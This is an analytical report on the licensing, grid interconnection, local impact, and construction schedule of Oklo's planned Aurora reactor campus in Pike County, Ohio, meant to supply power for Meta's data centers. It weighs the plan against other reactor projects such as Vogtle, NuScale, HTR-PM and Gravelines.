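Oklo seems to have made limited progress on the site in 2026. Its April and July fact sheets both list 2026 as the start of site development but report no results, and AlphaSense's summary of the November earnings call includes no verifiable details of the work.

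### A much larger neighbor

Oklo's plan stopped being the most ambitious on the reservation in August, when OpenAI joined SB Energy, Nvidia and DOE in a data center project there (Shillcock, 2026, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*). The partners plan six years of construction. In October, Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, promoted a related power investment. Steffen (2026), in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*, put the investment at $33 billion and reported that the data center could become the largest in the world.

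The project would compete with Oklo for workers. J News Network's *Leaders talk jobs, investment as PORTS campus takes shape in Pike County* (2026) cites federal projections of up to 30,000 construction jobs at peak, more than the population of Pike County. Even if only half those jobs appear, Oklo would have to hire welders and electricians in one of the tightest construction labor markets in the country. Oklo would also have to show the NRC that a fire or explosion at any large gas installation next door couldn't disable its reactors.

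The neighboring SB Energy data center could help by paying for roads, water pipes and power lines that Oklo might share. It has also changed local politics. On November 24, residents filled a county commissioners' meeting in Waverly and spoke for more than three hours about their land, health and homes, according to *Do our lives not matter?* (Salley, 2026). They objected to terms for the data center, not to Oklo's reactors. But Oklo will also need public hearings, and many of the same people will probably attend.

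### Local support and opposition

Kevin Shoemaker, SODI's lawyer, has worked for decades to bring employers to the reservation. He called the Oklo project "transformative for the entire area and perhaps the state" (Jarrell, 2026, *Meta’s nuclear strategy puts Ohio at forefront of data center power push*). His support is unsurprising, since SODI exists to redevelop this land and helped Oklo buy it. Shayna Fritz of the Ohio Conservative Energy Forum and Ryan Evans of Chambers for Innovation and Clean Energy also praised Meta's nuclear deals, but they lead energy advocacy groups and were not speaking for Pike County residents.

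The opposition is older than Oklo. Vina Colley, a former electrician at the enrichment plant, has campaigned for decades over contamination and workers' illnesses. The Ohio Nuclear Free Network, which Pat Marida coordinates, opposes new nuclear development at Piketon. There doesn't seem to be a poll of residents' views on the Oklo campus, so it's unclear which side has more support.

Jobs are the main local argument for the project. In its January release, which Powering It All reprinted, Oklo promised "thousands of construction and long-term operations jobs." Forster's figure for Oklo and Centrus combined is lower, at more than 1,000 construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones. Centrus had already forecast 1,000 construction jobs and 300 permanent ones from its expansion, which would account for most of Forster's total.

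TerraPower expects its 345 MW plant in Wyoming to need about 1,600 workers at the peak of construction and 250 permanent staff. At the same number of permanent staff per megawatt, Phase 1 in Ohio would employ roughly 110 people and the full campus about 870. So "thousands" is reasonable for construction over several phases, but not for permanent jobs. The number of permanent jobs could be even lower, because Oklo wants to run several reactors with one team. A smaller staff would make Oklo's electricity cheaper but would also reduce the benefit to Pike County.

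The tax claim is sound, though the amounts may disappoint. Ohio taxes power plant equipment on a fraction of its value, and in 2025 the legislature cut that fraction for new generating plants from 24 percent to 7 percent. If Phase 1 costs the illustrative $1.5 billion, all of it counts as equipment, and local tax rates add up to 6 percent, the first year's bill would be

$1.5 billion × 0.07 × 0.06 = $6.3 million

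The tax bill would be $6 million a year, compared with $21.6 million under the old rule. It would shrink as the equipment aged, and the same law may allow a tax exemption for the first few years if the county has the land designated as a brownfield. Even so, $6 million is a lot for a county of about 27,000 people, and most of it would normally go to schools.

### State approval

Ohio requires a certificate from its Power Siting Board to build a generating plant of 50 MW or more. Oklo's 30 MW plan from 2023 would have been below that threshold, but a single 75 MWe Aurora exceeds it. New high-voltage lines can also need certificates.

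A developer first notifies the Ohio Power Siting Board and holds a public meeting. It then files an application, which the board's staff check for completeness and investigate. The board takes public comments at a local hearing and formal evidence at a second hearing, then votes. It considers the plant's effects on land, water, wildlife and the grid, but it can't reject a reactor over radiation safety, which federal law leaves to the NRC. Residents who want to argue about noise, traffic or water use will have a better chance before the board than at the NRC.

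Oklo does not mention an application to the board in its 2026 fact sheets or its January release. By contrast, Elementl Power (2026), which wants to build a nuclear plant about 50 miles to the east in Meigs County, listed the board alongside the NRC in its June announcement as an agency whose approval it would need. State approval usually takes much less time than an NRC license, so Oklo can file later, but it can't skip the process.

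### Getting onto the grid

Piketon has unusually strong grid connections because the old plant used so much electricity. In 1952 a group of utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation to supply it. They built two coal plants with a combined capacity of almost 2,400 MW, and 345-kilovolt lines to carry the power. In principle, the lines that delivered 2,000 MW to the old plant can carry the new campus's 1,200 MW to the grid.

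The lines' present spare capacity is harder to judge. The coal plants now sell power to other customers over the same network, and DOE has demolished one of the enrichment plant's two large switchyards. The data center and its power supply would also need capacity on the lines. Only PJM's studies can show how much is left for Oklo.

PJM stopped taking most new applications in 2022 while it worked through a backlog. Its first full round since then, Cycle 1, closed to applications on April 27, 2026. PJM studies the projects in this round together, in several steps.

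| Step | What happens | What the developer puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer submits a computer model of its plant and proof that it controls the site | A study deposit, plus $4,000 per MW: $600,000 for Phase 1, or $4.8 million for the full campus |
| First study | PJM estimates which lines and transformers the whole group would overload | About 10 percent of the developer's share of the upgrades, if it stays in |
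| Second study | PJM repeats the work without the projects that dropped out, and tests how the grid behaves during faults | About 20 percent |
| Final study | PJM settles the upgrades and each project's share of the cost | Security for the full share |
| Agreement | The developer signs with PJM and the local transmission owner, which builds the upgrades | The cost of the work |

Oklo appears to have applied to connect the Ohio campus in early 2026, which would put it in Cycle 1. But neither Oklo nor PJM has announced the request's size in megawatts, queue number or status. Oklo may have asked to connect only Phase 1. Elementl, for example, has requested a connection for the first 600 MW of a planned 1,500 MW, according to World Nuclear News' *Elementl Power plans BWRX-300 SMRs in Ohio* (2026).

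PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) reports that 715 of 811 applications, totaling 201.5 GW, passed the initial screening. They include 24 nuclear projects totaling 17.3 GW. PJM expects to complete Cycle 1 in 2028 and warns that only some of the projects will ever operate. Projects totaling another 51 GW have signed agreements but haven't been built, often because of state permits or slow equipment deliveries. An agreement in 2028 would give Oklo permission to connect, but the company would still have to wait for any new transformers and lines.

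The cost of grid upgrades is unlikely to decide whether the project goes ahead. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reviewed PJM's recent interconnection studies and found average costs of $84 per kilowatt for projects that had finished the process, $240 for those still in it and $599 for those that had withdrawn. At those rates, upgrades for Phase 1 would cost about $13 million, $36 million or $90 million. The highest figure is 6 percent of the illustrative construction cost. At the highest rate, the full campus would owe about $719 million, though the old plant's lines may keep its bill well below that.

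### The dispute over Virginia

On August 3, PJM dropped Oklo's application for a 750 MW project in Virginia from Cycle 1. Oklo complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM. The public version of the complaint didn't identify the project, so Utility Dive mentioned the Pike County campus in its first report. Oklo then confirmed that the project was the one in Virginia, according to Nuclear News' *Oklo claims PJM improperly dropped its Virginia project* (2026). The Virginia project would combine 150 MW of reactors with 300 MW of gas turbines and 300 MW of fuel cells.

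The main technical problem was a test called low-voltage ride-through. When lightning strikes a power line, the voltage nearby can collapse for a fraction of a second. A plant that disconnects then makes the disturbance worse, so PJM wants a model showing that the plant would stay connected. Oklo's *Emergency Complaint, Request for Fast Track Processing* (2026) argues that PJM's guidelines required the test only for the fuel cells, and that PJM posted its objections on a web portal on June 24 without emailing them. Oklo had twice asked for a meeting and received no reply. PJM (2026) answered that Oklo had never supplied a working model, even after a formal notice of the model's problems.

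FERC sided with PJM on September 24. It found that Oklo had not shown any violation of PJM's rules, according to Troutman Energy Report. Oklo had estimated in the complaint that missing the cycle would delay the project by at least 14 months. By the time of the decision, the estimate had grown to at least 18 months (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

The Ohio project should be easier. An all-Aurora campus would use only steam turbines and generators, which grid engineers have modeled for decades, and Oklo is already buying a standard Siemens set for Idaho. But the Virginia dispute resembles Oklo's 2020 license application, which the NRC also said lacked technical information. PJM may share the blame for poor communication this time. Still, with $3.1 billion, Oklo has the resources to monitor a web portal, and the same mistake in Ohio would delay the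 project by more than a year.

Even a finished plant can be delayed by a late grid connection. Nuclear News reported that Constellation, which is restarting the Crane reactor in Pennsylvania, warned that it might have to leave the plant idle for up to three years, and that FERC then granted a waiver that sped up the connection.

### How the campus would power Meta

Piketon and New Albany are about 80 miles apart on the same PJM grid, so Meta's computers would keep running on electricity from other plants if every Aurora reactor stopped. "Powering" Meta's data centers therefore means that Oklo adds roughly as much energy to the grid over a year as the contract assigns to Meta, and Meta pays for that energy.

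Location still matters because PJM sets a separate price at each point on the grid. In a hypothetical example, Meta guarantees Oklo $100 per MWh. If the market price in Pike County is $45, Meta pays Oklo the remaining $55. Meta also has to buy its own electricity in New Albany, and if the price there is $50, its total cost is $105. If the lines between the two places reach capacity and the New Albany price rises to $80 while Pike County stays at $45, Meta's total rises to $135, although Oklo has delivered what it promised. Meta's contract may work differently, but the example shows why Fritz told Jarrell that new generation "has to get to us somehow."

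Other plants will have to supply Prometheus until at least 2030. Jarrell wrote that developers in central Ohio are building power plants that each serve a single data center, including at Meta sites. Williams, a pipeline company, has been developing two gas plants of about 200 MW each for Meta in New Albany. Together they could supply two-fifths of the power for a 1 GW cluster. The rest would come from the PJM grid, which gets most of its electricity from gas and existing nuclear plants.

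On paper, Meta can call much of this power nuclear because it has contracted with Vistra for nearly 2,200 MW from two operating Ohio reactors, Perry and Davis-Besse. Most of the power in the Vistra deal is not new, since those reactors were already running. Evans told Jarrell that Meta's nuclear deals add new electricity to the system, which is true of the planned upgrades at Vistra's plants and of Oklo's reactors, if Oklo builds them. Fritz makes a better argument for the Vistra deal, which is that the contracts make the plants less likely to close, as their owners once threatened.

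### What it means for other customers

Oklo said in its January release that Meta was paying to add power that would support a reliable grid for everyone in the region. In an April fact sheet, Oklo (2026) went further, claiming that its model adds capacity "without shifting costs onto households or other ratepayers." In the July version, Oklo (2026) dropped that claim and said only that the campus would add capacity instead of increasing demand on existing resources.

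The region needs more power plants. PJM uses auctions to set what it pays plants to be available when demand is highest, and customers cover the cost in their bills. The price for most of the region rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 the next year and $329.17 the year after. In December 2025 PJM bought capacity for the year starting in June 2027 at $333.44, the maximum under its temporary price cap, and still fell about 6,600 MW short of its reliability target. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PJM’s Queue Freeze and Backlog Crisis Drive Up Energy Costs* attributes part of the increase to PJM's long pause in accepting new projects, but growing demand from data centers is the larger cause.

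If PJM counted 95 percent of an Aurora's rating, as it roughly does for existing reactors, Phase 1 would supply about 142 MW of capacity and the full campus 1,140 MW. That is 2 percent and 17 percent of the December shortfall. At the capped price, Phase 1 would earn

142 MW × $333.44 × 365 ≈ $17 million a year

from this market, on top of what it got for its energy. A supply increase of this size probably wouldn't lower bills while the auction stayed at the cap. It would make blackouts a little less likely, and it could bring prices down once the shortage was nearly over.

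But Meta's demand would arrive before the campus's supply. Prometheus was due to start in 2026 and could take about 600 MW from the grid even with both gas plants running. Phase 1 would supply a quarter of that, in 2030 at the earliest. Other customers would have to share a tighter supply for several years, and the campus would supply more than Prometheus takes from the grid only once later phases were running. PJM expects demand across its region to grow by up to 70 GW by 2038, and even the full campus would meet less than 2 percent of an increase that size. Oklo's claim about reliability is fair if the finished 1.2 GW campus is compared with Meta building its data centers and adding no supply, but it is much weaker for Phase 1 alone.

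In July 2025 Ohio regulators addressed another part of the problem, the cost of power lines, by approving a special tariff for AEP Ohio, the utility that serves New Albany. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years including a ramp-up period. A company that reserves 1,000 MW and uses 500 still pays for 850. AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centers then shrank from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many of the proposals were speculative. The tariff protects households from paying for lines that nobody uses, but it doesn't cover the cost of generation. It also may not apply to projects with earlier contracts, possibly including parts of Prometheus.

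To tie new demand more directly to new supply, PJM proposed cutting power first to large customers that hadn't brought matching generation. The rule would have made Meta's deal with Oklo more valuable, at least once the reactors were running. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. In November, PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. If FERC accepts the November proposal, Oklo could get faster answers for any of the 16 reactors it left out of its first application.

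## The schedule from site work to 1.2 gigawatts

Oklo aims to sell its first power from Ohio around 2030 and to finish the campus by 2034. Several steps in between have no public date. For these, the table gives an inferred date, which is the latest that would still let Phase 1 run by the end of 2030 if everything went quickly.

| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Oklo begins pre-construction and site characterization | Oklo's target |
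| End of January 2027 | Oklo submits a complete license application | Inference |
| 2028 | Aurora-INL starts up in Idaho | Oklo's target |
| 2028 | PJM finishes the grid studies for Cycle 1 | PJM's estimate |
| End of August 2028 | The NRC issues the license | Inference |
| 2029 | Centrus begins delivering HALEU | Contract date |
| End of August 2030 | Oklo begins loading fuel | Inference |
| "As early as 2030" | Phase 1 delivers about 150 MW | Oklo's target |
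| 2030 to 2035 | U.S. Forged Rings makes large Aurora parts in North Carolina | Contract date |
| 2034 | The campus reaches 1.2 GW | Oklo's target |

Oklo has said less lately about the two dates that matter most to Meta, 2030 for the first phase and 2034 for the full campus. It gave both in a January brochure (Oklo, 2026) but neither when it announced the fuel contracts in November. Its undated web page for the project, *Powering Ohio's clean energy future*, gives no dates at all. A company confident of 2030 would probably have repeated the date when it announced fuel for those reactors, though these omissions don't amount to a delay.

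### When the site work begins

In August an investor website reported that pre-construction in Ohio would begin in 2027 and groundbreaking in 2028. That contradicts the January brochure, in which Oklo planned to start pre-construction in 2026.

Oklo's documents weakly support the earlier date. Its July fact sheet still listed site development and pre-construction as "beginning 2026." In prepared remarks for the August earnings call, Oklo said the Ohio project had "moved deeper into execution" but gave no date for any work on the ground. AlphaSense's summary of the November call reports progress on site development, without details. None of these documents gives a date later than 2026 for pre-construction, or any date for groundbreaking.

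The two accounts may not be far apart, because "pre-construction" is a loose term. On its web page, Oklo describes the current work as site diligence, infrastructure planning, permitting preparation and community engagement, much of which takes place in offices and meeting rooms. Oklo could fairly call this pre-construction in 2026 and still not start earthmoving until 2027 or 2028.

The license application needs data from the site, so its timing depends on when fieldwork starts. Under NRC guidance, that data should include at least a year of weather measurements and the results of drilling. If Oklo began measuring in mid-2026, it would have a full year of weather data in mid-2027. It might be able to apply sooner by using records from the old enrichment plant next door. If it doesn't start until 2027, applying before 2028 will be difficult.

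### Working back from the end of 2030

The latest useful date for an application depends on how long four stages take.

The last stage runs from fuel loading to steady operation. Groves, which has no turbine, took almost four months from startup authorization to unrestricted operation. Vogtle 3 took more than nine months from fuel loading in October 2022 to commercial operation. The fast case below assumes four months for this stage, and the slow case assumes nine.

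Oklo's plan for its Aurora-INL plant in Idaho is the best guide to construction time. When Oklo broke ground there in September 2025, it aimed to start operating between late 2027 and early 2028, according to POWER Magazine's *Oklo Breaks Ground on INL Nuclear Fast Reactor Project*. That is 27 to 30 months for construction and startup together. The fast case assumes 28 months for Ohio, and the slow case assumes 45, a little less than Aurora-INL will take if it starts up in the autumn of 2029. Both cases assume that Oklo clears and excavates the Ohio site before it receives the license, which NRC rules generally allow.

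The fast case uses the NRC's 18-month limit for the license review. The slow case adds six months for pauses while the agency waits for Oklo's answers. The acceptance check before the review adds another month or two. NRC staff accepted Oklo's report on design criteria in 15 days, about half the usual time according to Oklo, but a full application is far longer.

| Stage | Fast case | Must begin by | Slow case | Must begin by |
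|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading and startup | 4 months | End of August 2030 | 9 months | End of March 2030 |
| Construction under the license | 24 months | End of August 2028 | 36 months | End of March 2027 |
| NRC review | 18 months | End of February 2027 | 24 months | End of March 2025 |
| Acceptance check | 1 month | **End of January 2027** | 2 months | **End of January 2025** |
| Total | 47 months | | 71 months | |

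Oklo has to submit a complete application by the end of January 2027 in the fast case, but in the slow case the deadline was almost a year before it signed with Meta.

Oklo can draw on its licensing work for the Idaho plant. In September 2025 it still intended to file a combined license application for that plant by the end of the year, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo breaks ground for first Aurora powerhouse*. But the final safety analysis for Idaho is unfinished, so Oklo is very unlikely to have a complete application for Ohio ready by the end of January. A construction permit application under Part 50 would be easier to finish, though Oklo hasn't announced that it will take this route.

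If Oklo applied at the end of 2027 instead, the same assumptions would put the start of Phase 1 in November 2031 in the fast case and November 2033 in the slow one.

The proposed Part 57 rules could help if a 75 MWe Aurora qualifies for them. The fast-case deadline would move to the end of July 2027 with the 12-month review that Oklo has mentioned to investors, or to the end of January 2028 with a six-month review.

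To begin loading fuel in August 2030, Oklo needs Centrus to deliver enough HALEU for the first cores by the end of 2029, if turning it into finished fuel takes eight months. That would be within the first year of deliveries, which may be too soon unless Oklo starts one reactor before the other.

### Fourteen more units in four years

The campus needs 14 more units after Phase 1. If the first two are running by the end of 2030 and the last by the end of 2034, Oklo has to finish

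14 units ÷ 4 years = 3.5 units a year

or one about every three and a half months. Its first Aurora, in Idaho, isn't due to start until 2028.

At 3.5 units a year, Oklo would have about seven units under construction at any time if each took two years to build, and ten or eleven if each took three. Oklo expected the Idaho project to create about 370 construction jobs. At that number per unit, the Ohio campus would need between 2,600 and 3,900 workers, though crews that moved from one unit to the next could reduce the total.

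The overlap also limits what Oklo can learn from Phase 1. In the fast case, each unit takes 28 months from the start of licensed construction to operation, so Oklo would have to start the third unit in December 2028. By the time Phase 1 delivered its first power, eight of the other 14 units would already be under construction, or 13 in the slow case. If lenders and investors wait to see Phase 1 run before they pay for the rest, Oklo can't finish by 2034.

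The next table shows what happens if Phase 1 is late.

| Phase 1 complete by the end of | Units a year needed to finish by the end of 2034 | Finish at 3.5 units a year | Finish at 2 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3.5 | 2034 | 2037 |
| 2031 | 4.7 | 2035 | 2038 |
| 2032 | 7 | 2036 | 2039 |

Even two units a year would be quick for a company building its first plants. At that rate, the campus would reach 1.2 GW in the late 2030s.

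Each group of units also needs a grid connection by the time the units are ready. Oklo is working with PJM and AEP, the utility that serves Pike County, on "an updated interconnection scheme" that would give it more flexibility. Oklo has not explained what will change. A more flexible connection could let Oklo add units as it finishes them, but a large change to a request that PJM is already studying could delay Oklo.

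### Who would build them

Oklo has agreements with three companies that could help it build reactors in series. The agreements differ considerably in how firmly they commit the parties to Ohio.

Kiewit's memorandum of understanding with Oklo covers planning for engineering, procurement and construction in Ohio, but only for Phase 1. It is not a construction contract. In its August remarks, Oklo said it wanted the two companies to develop methods that work for many plants rather than one.

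Siemens Energy's binding contract is for the Idaho plant's turbine and generator, but an earlier agreement made it the preferred supplier of this equipment for the Aurora design. Oklo expects using the same equipment at every plant to make manufacturing, construction and maintenance cheaper and to let plants share spare parts, according to World Nuclear News' *Oklo selects Siemens Energy to supply conventional island*. Siemens is probably the supplier least likely to delay the campus, because the turbine is a standard model.

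The newest agreement covers parts that are harder to make. Scott (2026), in *Oklo's (NYSE: OKLO) North Carolina Manufacturing Pact*, reported in November that Oklo had signed a long-term agreement with U.S. Forged Rings for reactor vessels and large structural components, which would be made at a single site in North Carolina between 2030 and 2035. Few factories can make large nuclear components, so reserving capacity early was wise.

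But U.S. Forged Rings' planned 2030 production start doesn't fit Phase 1 well. Builders have to install the vessel, connect the pipes and fill the system with sodium before they can load fuel. To open Phase 1 in 2030, they would probably need both vessels by the end of 2029. Oklo could buy the first two elsewhere, as it must for Idaho. Otherwise, Phase 1 will open after 2030.

The dates work better for the later units. To finish all 16 reactors in 2034, Oklo would need the last vessels around the end of 2033. The factory would therefore have to make 14 vessels in about four years for Ohio alone. Pumps, heat exchangers and control-rod drives would have to arrive at the same pace.

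### Oklo's case for small, repeated units

Oklo argues that small reactors are faster to build because factories can make more of the plant and less can go wrong on site. The company told investors on its November 2025 call that it could "deploy assets quickly and incrementally," adding capacity as customers needed it.

There is good reason to expect some improvement with repetition. Suppose construction time falls by 10 percent each time the number of finished units doubles. Going from one unit to 16 takes four doublings, so a 24-month job would shrink to

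24 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 16 months

The 10 percent rate is hypothetical, and to get the benefit Oklo has to keep the design the same.

If Oklo builds many units at once, a crew that pours a new foundation every few months can get better at it, even if none of the reactors is running yet. But a fault that appears only in operation is more dangerous, because Oklo may have built it into eight more plants by the time it is found. France's state-owned utility, EDF, has had this problem with its standardized reactors. After finding cracks in safety pipes at its Civaux plant in late 2021, it kept about a dozen reactors offline in 2022 for inspections and repairs.

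### Planned and actual dates elsewhere

Other reactor projects give an idea of how much first dates tend to slip.

| Project | Reactors | Planned start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerraPower, Kemmerer, Wyoming | One 345 MWe sodium-cooled fast reactor | 2028 | Under construction; 2030 at the earliest |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia | Two conventional reactors of about 1,100 MWe | 2016 and 2017 | July 2023 and April 2024 |
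| NuScale, for a group of Utah utilities | At first 12 small water-cooled reactors, later six | 2026, later 2029 | Canceled in November 2023 |
| HTR-PM, Shidao Bay, China | Two small gas-cooled reactors sharing a turbine of about 200 MWe | About 2017 | Grid connection in December 2021; commercial operation in December 2023 |

TerraPower's Kemmerer plant is the closest match in technology. Non-nuclear construction began there in June 2024, so even if the plant meets its 2030 date, it will take about six years to go from first site work to operation. Oklo would have about four years if fieldwork in Ohio began in 2026, and fewer if it began later. An Aurora makes roughly a quarter as much heat as Kemmerer's reactor, which should save time. TerraPower's delay so far came mainly from losing its Russian fuel supplier, so the delay is better evidence about HALEU supply than about how long it takes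 to build a sodium-cooled plant.

Vogtle's reactors are about 15 times the size of an Aurora and use a different coolant, so their seven-year delay is a poor forecast for Ohio. One cause of the delay is still relevant. The builders had planned to save time by assembling large sections from factory-made modules, but the factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, delivered many of them late or with defects, and workers had to fix problems on site. Factory production helps only if the parts arrive on time and without defects, and U.S. Forged Rings has yet to make an Aurora vessel.

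NuScale had the most similar sales pitch, which was to build small identical units in factories and add them in groups. Its project failed before construction, so it provides no evidence about construction speed. The expected price rose from $58 to $89 per MWh in early 2023, and the Utah group's members had signed up for only about a quarter of the output. NuScale also increased the size of each unit from 50 to 77 MWe, which required another NRC review. Oklo has a much richer customer in Meta, but it has also enlarged its reactor during development and has not published a price.

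China's HTR-PM is the closest match to Phase 1 in scale, with two small reactors and a little more total output. Construction began with the first concrete in December 2012. The plant was connected to the grid nine years later and reached commercial operation two years after that. Over the same period, China built many conventional reactors, several times as large, in five or six years each. This is the most discouraging comparison for Oklo, because an experienced nuclear industry with steady government support still took a long time to build a small plant of a new type. However, the gas-cooled design had its own difficulties, and China has not yet finished a second plant that would show how much faster a copy can be built.

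Oklo's best precedent for building quickly in series is Gravelines, on France's northern coast, where EDF connected four reactors of about 900 MWe to the grid between March 1980 and June 1981. That is close to the pace Oklo needs in Ohio. Each reactor took around five years to build, so EDF achieved that pace by building them in parallel. It started work at Gravelines before the first French reactor of that type was running. But EDF had state backing, and its reactors followed an American design that utilities had already operated at similar size. No fast reactor of the Aurora's size and fuel type has run, and Oklo would have to start work on the third Ohio unit at about the time the first Aurora starts up in Idaho.
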